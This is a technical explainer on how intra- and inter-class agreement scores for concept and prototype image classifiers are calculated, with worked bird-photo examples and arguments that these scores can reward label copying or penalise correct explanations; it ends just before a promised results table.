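# Consistency metrics for concept and prototype explanations: agreement within and between classes

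## Prototypes, concepts and four meanings of consistency

Some image classifiers have built-in explanations. Along with the predicted class, they output a list of concepts and a number for how strongly each one matched the image. A concept is a learned unit that a person should be able to name, such as "striped crown" or "wing bars". Consistency metrics compare these lists across images. Photographs of the same class should activate similar concepts, and photographs of different classes should activate different ones. Researchers can calculate the scores without human judges, and they report good scores as evidence that a model is interpretable. It is unclear whether good scores show that the concepts make sense to people or only that they separate the classes well, whatever they respond to.

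In this made-up example, a classifier receives two photographs of clay-coloured sparrows and one of a Brewer's sparrow, another small brown bird. The classifier has four concepts, which somebody named by looking at the image regions they match, and it outputs the following activations on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Photograph | Striped crown | Wing bars | Plain crown | Streaked nape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
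| Clay-coloured sparrow, first photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, second photograph | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Brewer's sparrow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Intra-class agreement is the average similarity between rows from the same class, and inter-class agreement is the average similarity between rows from different classes. This classifier does well on both, because the two clay-coloured sparrows have nearly the same row and the Brewer's sparrow has a very different one. But the table does not record where in the photographs the concepts matched. If the "wing bars" concept matched the wing in one photograph and a twig behind the bird in the other, the rows and both scores could still be the same.

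### From photograph to class score

A part-prototype network is a classifier that scores classes by how strongly regions of an image match its prototypes, which are learned reference patterns for parts of objects. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first one, ProtoPNet. It passes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through a convolutional network, a standard kind of neural network for images. The output is a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a few hundred numbers that describe roughly one region of the photograph. Each prototype is a list of as many numbers as a cell holds. For each of the 49 cells, the network calculates the distance d to the prototype and turns it into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The 49 similarities form a similarity map, which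 can be enlarged and laid over the photograph as a heat map. The network keeps only the largest similarity, which is the prototype's activation for the image.

In Chen and colleagues' worked example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow produces an activation of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, the formula implies squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Each class score is a weighted sum of activations. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the score for that species includes activations of 6.499 from a head prototype and 4.392 from a wing prototype, each multiplied by its weight.

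Each prototype in ProtoPNet belongs to one class. Every species has ten, so a model for 200 species has 2,000. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. One term in the training objective draws some region of each training image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and another pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other classes. Later in training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a training image of the same class, so that users can see the prototype as a real image patch.

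The training objective penalises a species' prototypes for matching other species, so it already favours low agreement between species, which is half of what the metrics reward. It can also force a prototype to distinguish between parts that a birdwatcher would call the same. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that has to match the wing of a chipping sparrow while ignoring the almost identical wing of a field sparrow.

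*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, lets classes share prototypes instead. Each layer of its feature map stands for one prototype, so the network has no separate reference vectors. At every position in the grid, the values across the layers sum to one, so that a region ideally belongs to a single prototype. A prototype's activation is again the maximum of its layer, here a presence score between 0 and 1. If an image gets the scores 0.9, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0 for six prototypes, the first, fifth and sixth are present. The weights from prototypes to classes cannot be negative and most are zero, so each relevant part found in the image adds to the class score.

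PIP-Net starts learning its prototypes without class labels. Training creates two altered versions of each image and rewards the network for assigning the same prototype to the same region in both. On bird photographs, the PIP-Net variant with fewer prototypes ends up with about 495, and each prediction uses about ten of them.

### Concept bottlenecks and concept vectors

Both networks learn their prototypes during training, and people have to work out afterwards what the prototypes show. A concept bottleneck model instead uses concepts that people have chosen in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train one part of a network to predict attributes such as wing colour and beak shape from the image, and another part to predict the class from those attributes alone. The training images therefore need attribute labels as well as class labels, but a user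 who spots a wrong attribute can correct it and see how the class prediction changes.

All of these designs turn an image into a concept vector, a list of activations with one entry per concept (a prototype is one kind of concept). *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes this vector as encoding the image "according to the concept vocabulary". Each row in the sparrow table is a concept vector with four entries, while ProtoPNet's concept vectors have 2,000.

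Some papers call the same list a "concept activation vector", but the term also has another meaning. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the TCAV method, uses it for a direction in a network's feature space. A user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and the method finds the direction in which the network's internal values shift when stripes are present. Each direction represents a single concept and applies to every image, so it differs from a concept vector, which covers all the concepts for one image. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the per-image list in its own model and for directions when describing earlier work.

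### The birds and the cars

Most of the published scores come from two photograph datasets. CUB-200-2011, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the usual split as 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, which leaves about 29 test photographs per species. For each photograph, one crowd worker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had, and the dataset also includes the positions of 15 body parts. Stanford Cars covers 196 models of car. Both datasets are fine-grained, meaning that their classes have the same parts and differ in the details.

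The attribute labels for the birds are noisy, and the usual remedy matters a good deal for any metric of class agreement. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. Removing rare attributes left 112, and every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, even if it shows only the head.

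Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these species-level labels with the original marks and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Yet the models that Koh and colleagues trained match the species-level labels about 97% of the time. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model can get that far above 82% only by predicting attributes typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. In the extreme case, it recognises the species and looks up the attributes. This is label copying, in which the activations encode the class rather than the visual property they are named after. Such a model would have perfect intra-class agreement whenever it got the species right.

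### Four properties under one name

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on part-prototype models and lists the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's open problems. The word "consistency", for example, covers at least four different properties.

Alehdaghi and colleagues use "consistency" to mean class agreement, the requirement that images of one class activate similar concepts. They measure it by the average similarity of concept vectors within a class and between classes. Intra-class and inter-class agreement measure only this property.

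Huang and colleagues use "consistency" for a property of a single prototype, which should mark the same pattern in different images. Their consistency score is the share of prototypes that reliably mark one annotated body part. Most readers probably have this meaning in mind when they see "consistency" in a table of results, because each prototype in a part-prototype network is supposed to stand for a specific part.

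A model can have perfect intra-class agreement even when a prototype doesn't stand for a single thing, as a toy example from Nauta and colleagues shows. They relabelled clip-art pictures of two children so that the children count as happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and as sad otherwise. A network with few prototypes could learn a single one that matches both suns and dogs. Every happy picture would then activate the same prototype, and agreement would be perfect. A person would rather have one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But in that model, a happy picture with only a sun and a happy picture with only a dog have no active prototype in common, so its agreement score is lower even though it is easier to understand.

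In a third sense, consistency means that the explanation should stay the same under small changes to the image, such as noise or compression. Most authors call this stability or continuity. Huang and colleagues test it by adding noise and checking whether each prototype still matches the same part. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, cite an experiment in which compression and noise too faint for people to notice drastically lowered ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

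Finally, consistency can mean that the same explanation comes back when somebody trains the model again. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, define it this way in ProtoScore, a benchmark for prototype explanations that focuses on time series and on prototypes of whole samples. They train further models under the same conditions, translate the new prototypes into the feature space of the model under test, and take the average distance to that model's own prototypes. The score is e raised to minus this average, so identical prototypes score 1 and an average distance of 1 gives about 0.37. (What Alehdaghi and colleagues call "stability" is close to this, since they extract the concepts again from ten subsets of the data and compare the results.)

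ProtoScore also has a noise test. On a set of heartbeat recordings, five models trained with one prototype method scored between 0.28 and 0.46 for consistency across training runs, but 0.97 or more when Monke and colleagues added slight noise to the recordings. Part of the gap comes from how the two scores are defined, because the noise test counts a change only when a different prototype becomes the nearest one. Still, a trained model's prototypes can be stable under noise and look rather different after retraining.

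### The Co-12 properties

A widely used vocabulary keeps most of this apart. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explainable AI, divides the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, the Co-12. Six concern its content:

- correctness, or whether the explanation is true to the model (many authors say faithfulness)
- completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour it covers
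- consistency, or whether identical inputs get identical explanations
- continuity, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations
- contrastivity, or whether it distinguishes one outcome from another
- covariate complexity, or how hard its ingredients are to understand

Another three concern presentation: compactness (size), composition (format) and confidence (whether the explanation comes with a measure of certainty). The last three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (fit with prior knowledge) and controllability (whether the user can interact with the explanation). The review also helps explain why automatic metrics are in demand. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, a third offered only anecdotal evidence for the quality of its explanations, and 22% included a study with people.

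| Property | Name in the literature | Place in the Co-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Images of one class activate similar concepts, images of different classes different ones | Consistency (Alehdaghi and colleagues) | Partly contrastivity |
| One concept marks the same pattern in different images | Consistency score (Huang and colleagues), purity (Nauta and colleagues) | Covariate complexity |
| The explanation survives small changes to the image | Stability score (Huang and colleagues), continuity (Monke and colleagues) | Continuity |
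| The explanation recurs across training runs | Consistency (Monke and colleagues) | Consistency |

Class agreement is harder to classify. The between-class part fits under contrastivity, which requires, among other things, that instances from different populations have dissimilar explanations. The within-class part only loosely resembles continuity, which concerns nearly identical inputs. Two images from the same class can differ much more. For example, one photograph of a species may show a male from the side and another a female from behind.

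For contrastivity, Nauta and Seifert suggest training an ordinary classifier on the prototypes' similarity scores and measuring how well it predicts the class. This test comes close to measuring class agreement, since high accuracy would mean that the scores carry information about the class. They treat whether people can understand the prototypes as a separate question, under covariate complexity, and recommend assessing it with annotated object parts and studies with human judges.

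## How agreement within and between classes is calculated, and what the formulas imply

The two agreement scores come from Alehdaghi and colleagues, who used them to compare PCMNet, their own part-prototype network, with ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. Both scores average the similarity of concept vectors over pairs of images, with the intra score using pairs from the same class and the inter score using pairs from different classes.

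The similarity between two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them, x·y / (|x| |y|). The dot product x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the length |x| is the square root of x·x. Two images whose activations have the same proportions have a cosine of 1, even if one image's activations are twice as strong as the other's. When activations cannot be negative, the lowest possible cosine is 0, and it occurs only if no concept is active in both images.

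In the sparrow table, the two clay-coloured sparrows have the vectors (0.9, 0.8, 0.0, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0). Their dot product is 1.44 and each vector has a squared length of 1.46, so their cosine is 1.44/1.46, or 0.99. The Brewer's sparrow has a cosine of 0.22 with the first photograph and 0.24 with the second. Intra-class agreement is therefore 0.99 (from a single pair) and inter-class agreement is 0.23.

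Alehdaghi and colleagues adapted their metrics from *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), but that paper's three criteria for prototypes (faithfulness, stability and sparseness) do not include class agreement. The PCMNet paper defines class agreement in only a few sentences, and one contains a slip, in stating that the ratio "between inter/intra-class similarity should be high". Read literally, this is inter divided by intra, which is 0.23 for the sparrows and would rise if the two species became harder to tell apart, reaching 1 if every image of every class had the same concept vector. The results table correctly has an upward arrow for intra and a downward arrow for inter, so the sentence presumably means intra divided by inter. The slip doesn't affect the published numbers, because the table lists the two averages separately and gives no ratio.

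### Differences, ratios and sets of active concepts

Ranking models by two scores is awkward. The simplest ways to combine them are the difference (intra-class minus inter-class agreement) and the ratio (intra-class divided by inter-class agreement), but these can rank models differently. A model with intra-class agreement of 0.50 and inter-class agreement of 0.01 has a difference of 0.49 and a ratio of 50. A model with scores of 0.99 and 0.10 has a larger difference, 0.89, but a ratio of only 9.9. When inter-class agreement is close to zero, small changes in it can change the ratio greatly. If the first model's inter-class agreement rose from 0.01 to 0.02, its ratio would halve, but its difference would only fall from 0.49 to 0.48.

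*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) used the same kind of averages earlier, but it grouped images by the concept they show, such as "airplane" or "person", and compared the internal values of a network layer. It then divided the agreement between two groups by the geometric mean of the agreement within each. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) calls this ratio separability. Both works correctly treat a low value as good, because the agreement between groups is the numerator here.

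Another option is to compare only which concepts are active, regardless of how strong their activations are. The Jaccard similarity of two images is the number of concepts active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) calculates the cosine and Jaccard similarity between the concepts a language model uses when it predicts an answer and those it uses when it writes out its reasoning. It counts a concept as active if its activation is above zero.

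A threshold of zero would be a poor choice for the sparrows. The first clay-coloured sparrow has three activations above zero, the second has a different three, and the Brewer's sparrow has all four. The two clay-coloured sparrows then have a Jaccard similarity of 2/4, or 0.5, but each has a similarity of 3/4, or 0.75, with the Brewer's sparrow. With a threshold of 0.5, the similarity is 1 between the clay-coloured sparrows and 0 between either of them and the Brewer's sparrow. Zero would be useless in ProtoPNet, because its similarity formula gives a positive value at any distance. Every prototype would count as active in every image, and every Jaccard similarity would be 1.

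*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) averages the Jaccard similarity between pairs of explanations, regardless of class, and counts a high average as a fault. Its explanations are lists of training examples, but the same calculation would work for concepts. With 200 classes of equal size, only about one random pair in 200 comes from the same class, so this average almost entirely reflects agreement between classes.

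### The scores depend only on class means and class sizes

Cosine agreement has a simple algebraic form. First divide each concept vector by its length. The cosine of two images is then just the dot product of the resulting unit vectors. Call the unit vectors of one class u₁ to uₙ and their average m. Multiplying out the squared length of their sum gives

|u₁ + … + uₙ|² = n + (the sum of uᵢ·uⱼ over all i ≠ j),

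where the n comes from multiplying each unit vector by itself. The left-hand side equals n²|m|², and the sum on the right has n(n − 1) terms. The average over pairs of different images is therefore

intra-class agreement = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1).

For two classes A and B, multiplying the two averages together produces every cross-class pair exactly once, so

agreement between A and B = m_A · m_B.

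The bird dataset's 5,794 test photographs form about 16.8 million pairs, but both scores can be calculated from just the 200 class means and the class sizes. The scores therefore cannot contain any information that is missing from the means.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* also compares each image with itself, which makes the average within a class |m|². This is too high for small classes. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) shows that if the images are a random sample from a class whose true mean has length A, |m|² is on average A² + (1 − A²)/n. The formula with n − 1 gives A² on average. If A² is 0.50, counting the self-comparisons would give about 0.52 with 29 photographs per species and 0.75 with two.

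Including self-comparisons also changes the separability ratio to m_A·m_B / (|m_A| |m_B|), the cosine of the angle between the two class means. The lengths of the means cancel out, so the ratio does not reflect how much the images within a class vary. Two classes whose images differ greatly among themselves can have the same ratio as two classes of near-identical images.

When a dataset has K classes of equal size, inter-class agreement averaged over all pairs of classes simplifies further to (K|M|² − a)/(K − 1), where M is the average of the class means and a is the average of their squared lengths. For 200 species, this is very close to |M|², the squared length of the overall average, whatever the individual classes look like.

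### Rotating the concepts

Rotating all concept vectors together doesn't change the angles between them, so both scores stay the same. But each entry of the new vectors mixes the old concepts.

For example, a 45-degree rotation can replace "striped crown" with the sum of "striped crown" and "plain crown" divided by √2, and "plain crown" with their difference divided by √2. The three sparrow photographs now have activations of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.71 for the sum and −0.64, −0.49 and 0.57 for the difference. The sum responds to any crown, striped or plain. Intra-class agreement is still 0.99 and inter-class agreement 0.23. With a random rotation of 2,000 concepts, every new concept would be a mixture of all the old ones and would probably have no name.

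*Network Dissection* (2017) tested such a rotation on a real network. The researchers trained AlexNet to recognise scenes, then compared the regions where each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer was most active with regions that people had labelled as objects, parts, materials, textures or colours. A unit counted as a detector for a labelled concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions' combined area. Applying a random rotation to the whole layer reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

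The rotated layer was exactly as useful for classification as the original, because the next layer can undo the rotation. *Network Dissection* concludes that interpretability is separate from the ability to distinguish classes and needs its own measurement. Cosine agreement is the same before and after the rotation, so it can't measure interpretability.

The same freedom arises in concept whitening, which shifts and rescales a layer's values so that the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any rotation of the result has these properties too, so choosing one requires outside information about what the concepts mean. A second training objective uses example images of each concept to rotate the axes so that images of airplanes, for example, have high values on the airplane axis.

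The rotation argument is limited because most rotations produce some negative activations, which ProtoPNet and PIP-Net cannot output. Rotation also changes the Jaccard similarity, because different entries become active. However, swapping the names "wing bars" and "striped crown" keeps every activation non-negative and leaves the cosine and Jaccard scores unchanged, even though two of the four names are now wrong.

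### Copying the label

A model with 200 concepts could activate exactly one concept for each species, a different one each time, whatever is visible in the photograph. Each concept vector would have a single 1 and 199 zeros, and would encode only the species label. Cosine and Jaccard similarity would both be 1 for any two photographs of the same species and 0 for any two photographs of different species. No explanation can score better on these metrics, yet the model would get these scores even if a concept named "streaked nape" did not respond to streaked napes.

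A real model sometimes gets the species wrong, which lowers the score. Suppose it copies its predicted label into the vector and is right for 85% of photographs, with the errors scattered over many other species. Two photographs of the same species then get the same vector about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so intra-class agreement is about 0.72. For such a model, the score indirectly measures accuracy.

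A concept bottleneck model that copies the species-level attribute labels of Koh and colleagues also has perfect intra-class agreement, but its inter-class agreement is above 0 because many species share attributes.

Classifiers without any concepts can approach the same perfect score. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how, late in training, the last-layer values for images of one class become increasingly alike, while the class means spread out at equal angles. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, whose activations cannot be negative. Given enough training, the vectors of all training examples in a class point in the same direction, at right angles to those of other classes, so the agreement scores are exactly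 1 within classes and 0 between them.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that any two examples from the same class are positively correlated to begin with, and that any two from different classes are negatively correlated. It also covers only the training examples, and test images can behave differently. Still, training to tell the classes apart is enough to produce the perfect score, even though nobody designed this network's hidden units to be concepts and nothing in the training objective makes them nameable.

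### Adding a constant to every activation

A classifier can also separate its classes well and have high inter-class agreement. If every activation in the sparrow table goes up by 1, intra-class agreement rises from 0.986 to 0.998 and inter-class agreement rises from 0.23 to 0.88, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.76 to 0.12. The concepts still respond to the same things, and the photographs are as easy to classify as before, because the final layer can subtract the constant.

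*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* explains this geometrically. If all images lie far from the origin, they all seem to be in the same direction when viewed from it. The paper also measured the effect in one of the later layers of ResNet18, a common image classifier. The average cosine between images of different concepts was about 0.74. Adding a training objective that made the layer distinguish the concepts left the average at about 0.74. Concept whitening, which subtracts the average vector among other things, reduced it to 0.05. The separability ratio was 0.94 for the standard network, 0.85 with the extra objective and 0.35 with whitening.

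The effect matters for comparisons between ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, whose activations have different scales. PIP-Net's presence scores can be close to 0 for absent prototypes, but ProtoPNet's similarities never reach 0. In a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of 200 species, a photograph might activate its own species' prototypes at 3.954 (the value for the sparrow head in the example by Chen and colleagues) and all the others at 0.3. Two species would then have a cosine of 0.60, mostly because of the 1,980 prototypes that belong to neither. If the activations of 0.3 were 0 instead, the cosine would be 0. Anyone comparing the two networks therefore needs to know whether the activations were rescaled first.

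Subtracting the average vector from all images removes the constant, but it also makes the average inter-class agreement nearly meaningless. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors average to zero and have equal lengths, their mean cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For the means of 200 bird species, that is −0.005, whether or not the concepts make sense. The researchers had once cited a mean cosine near this value as evidence about a language model, and they now regard that evidence as void. They recommend looking at how much the individual cosines vary, which the identity does not fix. For bird species, the variation would at least show which pairs have similar explanations.

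### Correct explanations with poor scores

So far, bad or unchanged explanations have received good scores. The reverse also happens.

Suppose two species each have four visible traits and share three of them, so there are five distinct traits in total. If each trait is a concept, a correct explanation activates four of the five concepts for each species, and the vectors are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 3 and each has a squared length of 4, so their cosine similarity is 0.75. Three concepts are active in both species and five are active in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.6. Both values would count as high inter-class agreement, although every concept is correct and the species are that similar. In general, if each species has k active concepts and s of them are shared, the cosine similarity is s/k and the Jaccard similarity is s/(2k − s).

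A model could bring both values down to 0 by learning each shared trait twice, once for each species. It would then have eight concepts instead of five, and users would have to work out why two of them show the same kind of wing. Huang and colleagues describe this situation for the chipping sparrow and the field sparrow. A model could also lower the cosine by making the unshared concepts stronger. If the fourth trait of each species had an activation of 2, the cosine would drop from 0.75 to 0.43 without any change in what the concepts detect.

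Many researchers want concepts that are shared between classes. Alehdaghi and colleagues themselves write that concepts such as lights, wheels and windows, which many car models share, are crucial for explainability. But PCMNet calculates cluster centres separately for each class, and each entry in its concept vectors measures how similar a part of the image is to one of these centres, so even a wheel has different entries for different car models.

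Variation within a species causes the opposite problem. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red shoulder patch, while females are brown and streaked. Suppose a correct explanation activates four concepts for each sex, and the sexes share only one, perhaps the pointed beak. Two males have a cosine of 1, as do two females, but a male and a female have a cosine of 0.25. With equal numbers of each sex, about half of all pairs are mixed, so intra-class agreement is about (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. For 15 males and 15 females, it is 0.61.

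A model that copies the label scores 1 on the same photographs, and so would a model that recognised only the beak and missed every difference between the sexes. To score above 0.625, a model has to leave out some of the differences between males and females or give them less weight.

### Comparing explanations by prediction instead of class

All of these problems involve the assumption that images of the same class should have similar explanations. Two earlier proposals use the model's predictions instead of this assumption.

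In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) compare heat maps that show how important each pixel is to a prediction, using the same image and different models. They decided against comparing heat maps of different images because the same feature may appear in different places in two images, and two heat maps may highlight the same place for different reasons. A concept vector avoids the first problem because it doesn't record locations.

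The training data is divided into five parts, and five models are trained, each leaving out a different part. For every image, the explanation from the model that never saw it is compared with the explanations from the other four. The distance between two heat maps is 1 minus the absolute rank correlation of their pixels. Distances go into one set if both models classify the image correctly and into another if only one does. If both models are wrong, the distance is ignored.

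Relative consistency (ReCo) measures how well a distance threshold can separate the two sets. For each threshold, Fel and colleagues take the share of distances below it that come from models that agree, add the share of distances above it that come from models that disagree, and subtract 1. ReCo is the highest value that any threshold achieves, and 1 means perfect separation.

Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for models that agree, and 0.5 and 0.7 for models that disagree. At a threshold of 0.6, four of the five distances at or below it come from agreement and the only distance above it comes from disagreement, so the value is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. Fel and colleagues call this "balanced accuracy", but the usual version of that measure uses the share of each set that falls on the correct side of the threshold, which gives 0.75 for the same distances at a threshold of 0.3. The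 difference can be large when the models are accurate, because most distances then come from agreement, and so do most of those below even a very high threshold.

On 50 ImageNet classes, ReCo was 0.59 for RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, and 0.02 for SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies. But SmoothGrad's score on a dataset of small images rose from 0.15 to 0.90 when Fel and colleagues switched to networks whose output can change only gradually with the input. The score therefore depends on both the model and the explanation method. ReCo also fell when they damaged up to 30% of a model's layers or trained it with up to 30% wrong labels, while a common measure of faithfulness hardly changed.

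If researchers applied ReCo to concept vectors, the blackbirds would no longer be a problem, because no male would have to match a female. Shared concepts would also be less of a problem. But models that copy their predicted labels into their concept vectors would get a perfect score, because two models' vectors would be identical whenever both were right and different whenever only one was.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) reverses the direction of class agreement. Its consistency criterion requires inputs with the same explanation to get the same prediction. An image's score is the probability that another image with exactly the same explanation has the same predicted label, and the model's score is the average over all images. For example, if a model explains two landscapes with "contains a zebra", it should classify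 both as savannah. A second criterion, sufficiency, requires the model to also classify an image as savannah if it contains a zebra but has a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

Their consistency score equals the accuracy of guessing a label at random from the explanation alone, with probabilities that match how often each label occurs with that explanation. In the blackbird example, the male and female explanations each occur with only one species, so consistency is 1. It is also 1 for the two species with three shared traits if the explanation includes the fourth trait. If the explanation listed only the three shared traits and both species were equally common, consistency would be 0.5.

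For many concept models, though, the score is 1 by design. ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and concept bottleneck models calculate the class from the concept vector alone, so identical vectors always lead to identical predictions, even if the concepts copy the label or are rotated. PCMNet is an exception because it also uses features from outside its prototype regions. The score becomes informative when the explanation is shorter than the full vector, for example when users see only the ten strongest concepts.

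Consistency is also hard to measure when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a system with a consistency of 1 from one with 0.5. Their estimate counts a unique explanation as 0. In an experiment with film reviews, the estimate was 0.0 for explanations that highlighted every word, although their true consistency was 1. It was 0.69 for highlighting the word with the largest weight and 0.37 for always highlighting the first word.

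Grouping similar explanations helps, but the result depends on how they are grouped. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on explanations that assign a number to each feature in a set of census records. The estimate was 0.02 with the exact numbers, 0.95 after coarse rounding, 0.68 with only the signs and 0.15 with only the ranking. Concept vectors with decimal values would raise the same issue as the Jaccard threshold. Sufficiency also requires being able to check whether an explanation applies to another input. *DISCRET* (2024), which explains estimates of treatment effects, reports sufficiency only for methods whose explanations are rules.

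### How many classes share a concept

The scores above are averages over whole explanations, so they don't show which concepts are shared. Concept-label entropy does, because it is calculated separately for each concept. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an image classifier that has one set of concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A concept's total activation on the images of one class, divided by its total activation on all images, gives that class's share p. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all classes.

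A concept's entropy is 0 if it fires for a single class and ln 1000, about 6.9, if its activation is spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of classes, which is easier to read. If 90% of a concept's activation falls on one species and 10% on another, the entropy is 0.33 and the effective number is 1.4. An even split between the two gives an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of 2.

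*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) calculates a similar entropy from only the images that activate a concept most strongly. The result can be lower because a concept may activate most strongly on images from one class and more weakly on many images from other classes.

In *FaCT*'s models, a fox-head concept occurs in only two classes, while concepts for animal eyes, fur and white shirts occur in many. Shared concepts can help explain mistakes. When one model classified a picture of basketball as volleyball, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both classes.

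If activations cannot be negative, the agreement between two classes is exactly 0 only if no concept is ever active in both. A perfect inter-class score of 0 across the whole dataset therefore requires every concept to have an entropy of 0, meaning it is active in only one class. Such a model could not have a concept for animal eyes that was active for more than one species.

But entropy, like the agreement scores, is calculated from activations and class labels, without any information about what the concept matched. A concept can have low entropy because it matches a real trait that only one species has or because it copies the class label. Entropy can be high both for a concept that matches animal eyes and for one that is active in every image for no reason.

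### Causes of high and low scores

Intra-class and inter-class agreement can each be high or low, whether the concepts are good or bad. But across a whole dataset, low intra-class agreement can't occur together with high inter-class agreement. For any two class means, m_A·m_B is at most the average of |m_A|² and |m_B|², because the squared length of their difference cannot be negative. With classes of equal size, average inter-class agreement is therefore at most the average of |m|². That average exceeds intra-class agreement only by the correction for self-comparisons, which is about 0.02 for 29 photographs per species and an |m|² of 0.5. Even meaningless concepts will therefore have intra-class agreement about as high as inter-class agreement, or higher. Intra-class agreement can be clearly lower only for individual classes.

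| Within classes | Between classes | Possible good cause | Possible bad cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Each class has visible traits of its own, and the concepts match them | The concepts copy the label, or they separate the classes but have no nameable meaning |
| High | High | The classes really share most of their traits | A constant raises all activations, or a few concepts are active in every image |
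| Low | Low | The classes vary internally, for example between males and females, and the concepts reflect this | Several concepts duplicate one another, and images of one class activate different copies |
| Low | High (individual classes only) | A varied class resembles a uniform class that has the traits of all its forms | The concepts respond to pose or background, which vary within the class and recur in other classes |

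## Scores reported for trained image classifiers

Alehdaghi and colleagues calculated agreement within and between classes for five trained networks on the car and bird photographs. Their own network, PCMNet, has by far the lowest agreement between classes. On the cars, an ordinary network without concepts has the highest agreement within classes.

### How PCMNet builds its concepts

PCMNet starts from the feature map of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. At each position, it divides the features among a few object parts, such as lights or wheels, and a remainder for everything else. It learns the parts without part labels. One training term penalises features that are more than 0.3 away from their part's reference vector, and reference vectors that are less than 1.5 apart. The 0.3 margin lets the same part differ between classes.

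PCMNet then processes each class separately. For each car model, it collects the wheel features from all training images and groups them with DBSCAN, a clustering method that does not need the number of groups in advance. The centre of each group becomes a concept. This produces 3,092 concepts for 196 car models and 2,954 for 200 bird species, or about 15 per class. A concept's activation is the similarity between its centre and the matching part of the image.

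This design makes low inter-class agreement easier to achieve. If two car models with similar wheels shared one wheel concept, images of both would activate it fully, and their cosine on that entry alone would be 1. PCMNet has a separate wheel concept for each model. If each car activates its own concept at 1 and the other model's at 0.2, the vectors are (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and the cosine is 0.38.

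Separate wheel concepts alone do not guarantee a cosine below 1, because if the network produced identical features for both wheels, each car would activate both concepts at 1. But PCMNet also trains its part features to distinguish the classes, which makes the wheel features of different car models less similar.

As a rough calculation, suppose a photograph activates the 16 or so concepts of its own car model at 1 and the other 3,076 at one low level. That level would have to be about 0.006 to produce PCMNet's reported inter-class agreement of 1.88%, so the wheels of one model would barely activate the wheel concepts of any other. Alehdaghi and colleagues plot the part features and point out that lights, wheels and windows from different car models lie close together, which they take as a sign of shared concepts. If agreement between classes is that low, the concept vectors can reflect hardly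 any of this sharing.

The concept vector is also only part of what PCMNet uses to classify images. When Alehdaghi and colleagues removed it and kept only the features from outside the parts, accuracy on cars was still 79.4%, compared with 87.5% for the full network. The agreement scores do not cover these other features.

### PCMNet compared with four other networks

The table gives cosine similarities multiplied by 100, with the published deviations. PIP-Net appears twice because Alehdaghi and colleagues tested it with two underlying networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. For the ordinary ResNet-50, they used the network's own features in place of concepts.

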